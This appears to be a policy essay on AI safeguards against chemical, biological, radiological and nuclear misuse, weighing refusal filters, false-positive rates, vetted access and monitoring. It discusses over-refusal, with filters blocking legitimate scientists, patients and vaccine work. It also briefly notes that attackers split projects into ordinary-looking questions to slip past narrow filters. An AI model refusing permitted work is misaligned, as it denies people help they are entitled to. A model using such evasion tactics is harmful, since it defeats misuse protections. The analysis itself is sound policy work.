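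How many wrong refusals are acceptable depends on how much harm each correct one prevents. Suppose that one harmful conversation in 100,000 would lead to an attack that wouldn't otherwise happen, and that a filter blocks 1,000 honest conversations for each harmful one. If the attack would kill a million people, the filter saves one expected life for every 100 honest conversations it blocks. If the attack would kill 100 people, the filter saves one expected life for every million honest conversations it blocks. A developer could accept considerable inconvenience to users in the first case, but could justify the filter in the second only if each wrong refusal did almost no harm. The same standard can therefore justify a broad filter in one domain and a narrow one in another.

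Refusals can also lead to deaths. If a vaccine would save 10,000 people a year, a one-week delay would mean about 190 more deaths, nearly twice as many as in the smaller attack in the example. Most refusals don't delay anything so important, and a scientist can usually find the answer elsewhere. But a filter that covers all of virology also affects the few projects where a delay would matter most.

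### Narrower filters, vetted access and monitoring

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review that covers CBRN threats and cyberattacks, groups current safeguards into five practices. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, control who has access, and test the model before release. The review sets out the evidence, limitations and research priorities for each separately. All five need further research, so evidence that one works does not show that the others do.

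Companies can reduce false positives by defining more carefully what a filter should block. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company sorts uses into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible and those that could be either, and trains its classifiers on artificial examples of each. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote these rules for Fable 5 and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the system then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors with everyday questions. Professional researchers benefited much less because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

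Developers also partly choose the error rate. In the 2025 classifier study, the team capped the extra false positives it would accept, for example at 0.5% in one set of longer conversations, and then chose the settings that caught the most attacks within those caps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later two-stage system, in which a simple detector reads the model's internal activity, followed by a stronger combination of classifiers. It reports that this system was the most robust of those compared, with refusal rates on real traffic that it describes as acceptable.

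Passing a blocked question to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, hinders users less than refusing it. But this works only if the weaker model answers, and newer versions of that model may have stricter filters, as Constantinides and Quick found with Opus 5.5.

Vetted access lets a company keep a broad filter for the public and remove it for people who need the help. Anthropic has exempted some users from its classifiers since 2025, after manually checking that their organisations are legitimate, follow its policies and handle information securely. OpenAI's plan for biodefence also lets the company narrow or revoke a user's access later. For specialised biological models, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls access control the most consequential safeguard, because it determines whether a developer can enforce the later ones. These models can't detect a user's intent or refuse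 a request, so their safety depends mostly on outside controls.

The main weakness of vetted access is that it leaves out some legitimate researchers. OpenAI's program is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 first to a set of US organisations, though it plans to include international partners. A Nigerian laboratory working on Lassa fever, which mainly affects West Africa, may wait longer for access than an American drug company. Small firms and independent scientists may also struggle to prove they are legitimate.

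Vetting can't guarantee good intentions. Leitenberg attributes the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at a leading biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed vetting. A company that exempts vetted users from its filters therefore still has to monitor what they do.

Monitoring without blocking burdens honest users the least, because they get their answers straight away. Anthropic's offline monitors can also be more accurate than its live classifiers, since they don't have to produce a result within moments. Monitoring can't take back an answer, so it is less suitable for a domain where a single answer could remove an attacker's last obstacle. It is better suited to threats that need many conversations over a long period, because the company can close the account before the work is finished. Anthropic considers such threats typical of the ways a model could help with CBRN weapons.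 Monitoring also requires the company to keep records of private conversations, which hospitals and drug companies may not allow.

### Whether a shared standard restricts chemistry and nuclear science too much

A shared standard can restrict chemists and nuclear scientists only if developers apply safeguards to chemical and nuclear questions. The laws that name all four domains don't require a classifier for each, and Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biology. If Claude refused a chemist's question in mid-2025, the refusal may have come from the model's ordinary safety training or a filter meant for biology, but not from a dedicated chemical weapons classifier under ASL-3.

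*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested complied with explicitly harmful chemical requests. On one set of questions, only Meta's Llama-3.1-8b refused as often as it should have, at 92.7%. On another set, two of Alibaba's models refused only 31% and 34% of the time. These results contradict the idea that the CBRN label had already made AI useless for chemists, though they don't describe the newest models from the most careful companies.

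The restrictions have grown since then. OpenAI's safeguards now cover chemical as well as biological threats, and Anthropic's biological filter for Fable 5 also catches questions about toxicology and molecular design. A toxicologist who wants fewer refusals would gain little if Anthropic removed chemistry from its policy but left the biological filter alone, because the two fields overlap and the filter would still catch toxicology questions.

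The complaint would be much stronger if developers extended their broadest biological safeguards to chemistry and nuclear science. A company that blocked almost all chemistry, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, would turn away students, factory engineers and pesticide researchers to prevent attacks that could kill far fewer people than biological ones. Blocking almost all nuclear science would hinder work on radiotherapy and reactor safety but do little to stop governments, which are the most likely users of nuclear help and can get it elsewhere. A fully shared standard would require both policies if "the same safeguards" meant equally broad filters.

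Supporters of a shared standard can reply that a narrow filter would hardly interfere with legitimate work in any domain. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic aimed in 2025 to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. The increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points suggests that most users would hardly notice such a filter. A company could block detailed help with making or using a weapon in all four domains and still answer questions about chlorine exposure, radiation doses for tumours and reactor cooling.

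However, a narrow filter lets more misuse through, particularly when an attacker splits a project into ordinary-looking questions or hides the hazard in a data file. This is a good reason to accept broader blocking where a mistake could contribute to a pandemic, but a weaker reason in domains where the worst plausible attack is much smaller.

Broad blocking of biology may already hinder medicine more than narrow chemical and nuclear filters ever would. Vaccine designers, clinical microbiologists and drug developers are among those the current filters obstruct most, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that some companies' policies also slow public access to AI agents that can operate biological tools. A developer worried about lost benefits would therefore probably restore more useful work by opening vetted access to biologists outside the United States than by dropping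 its chemical and nuclear safeguards.
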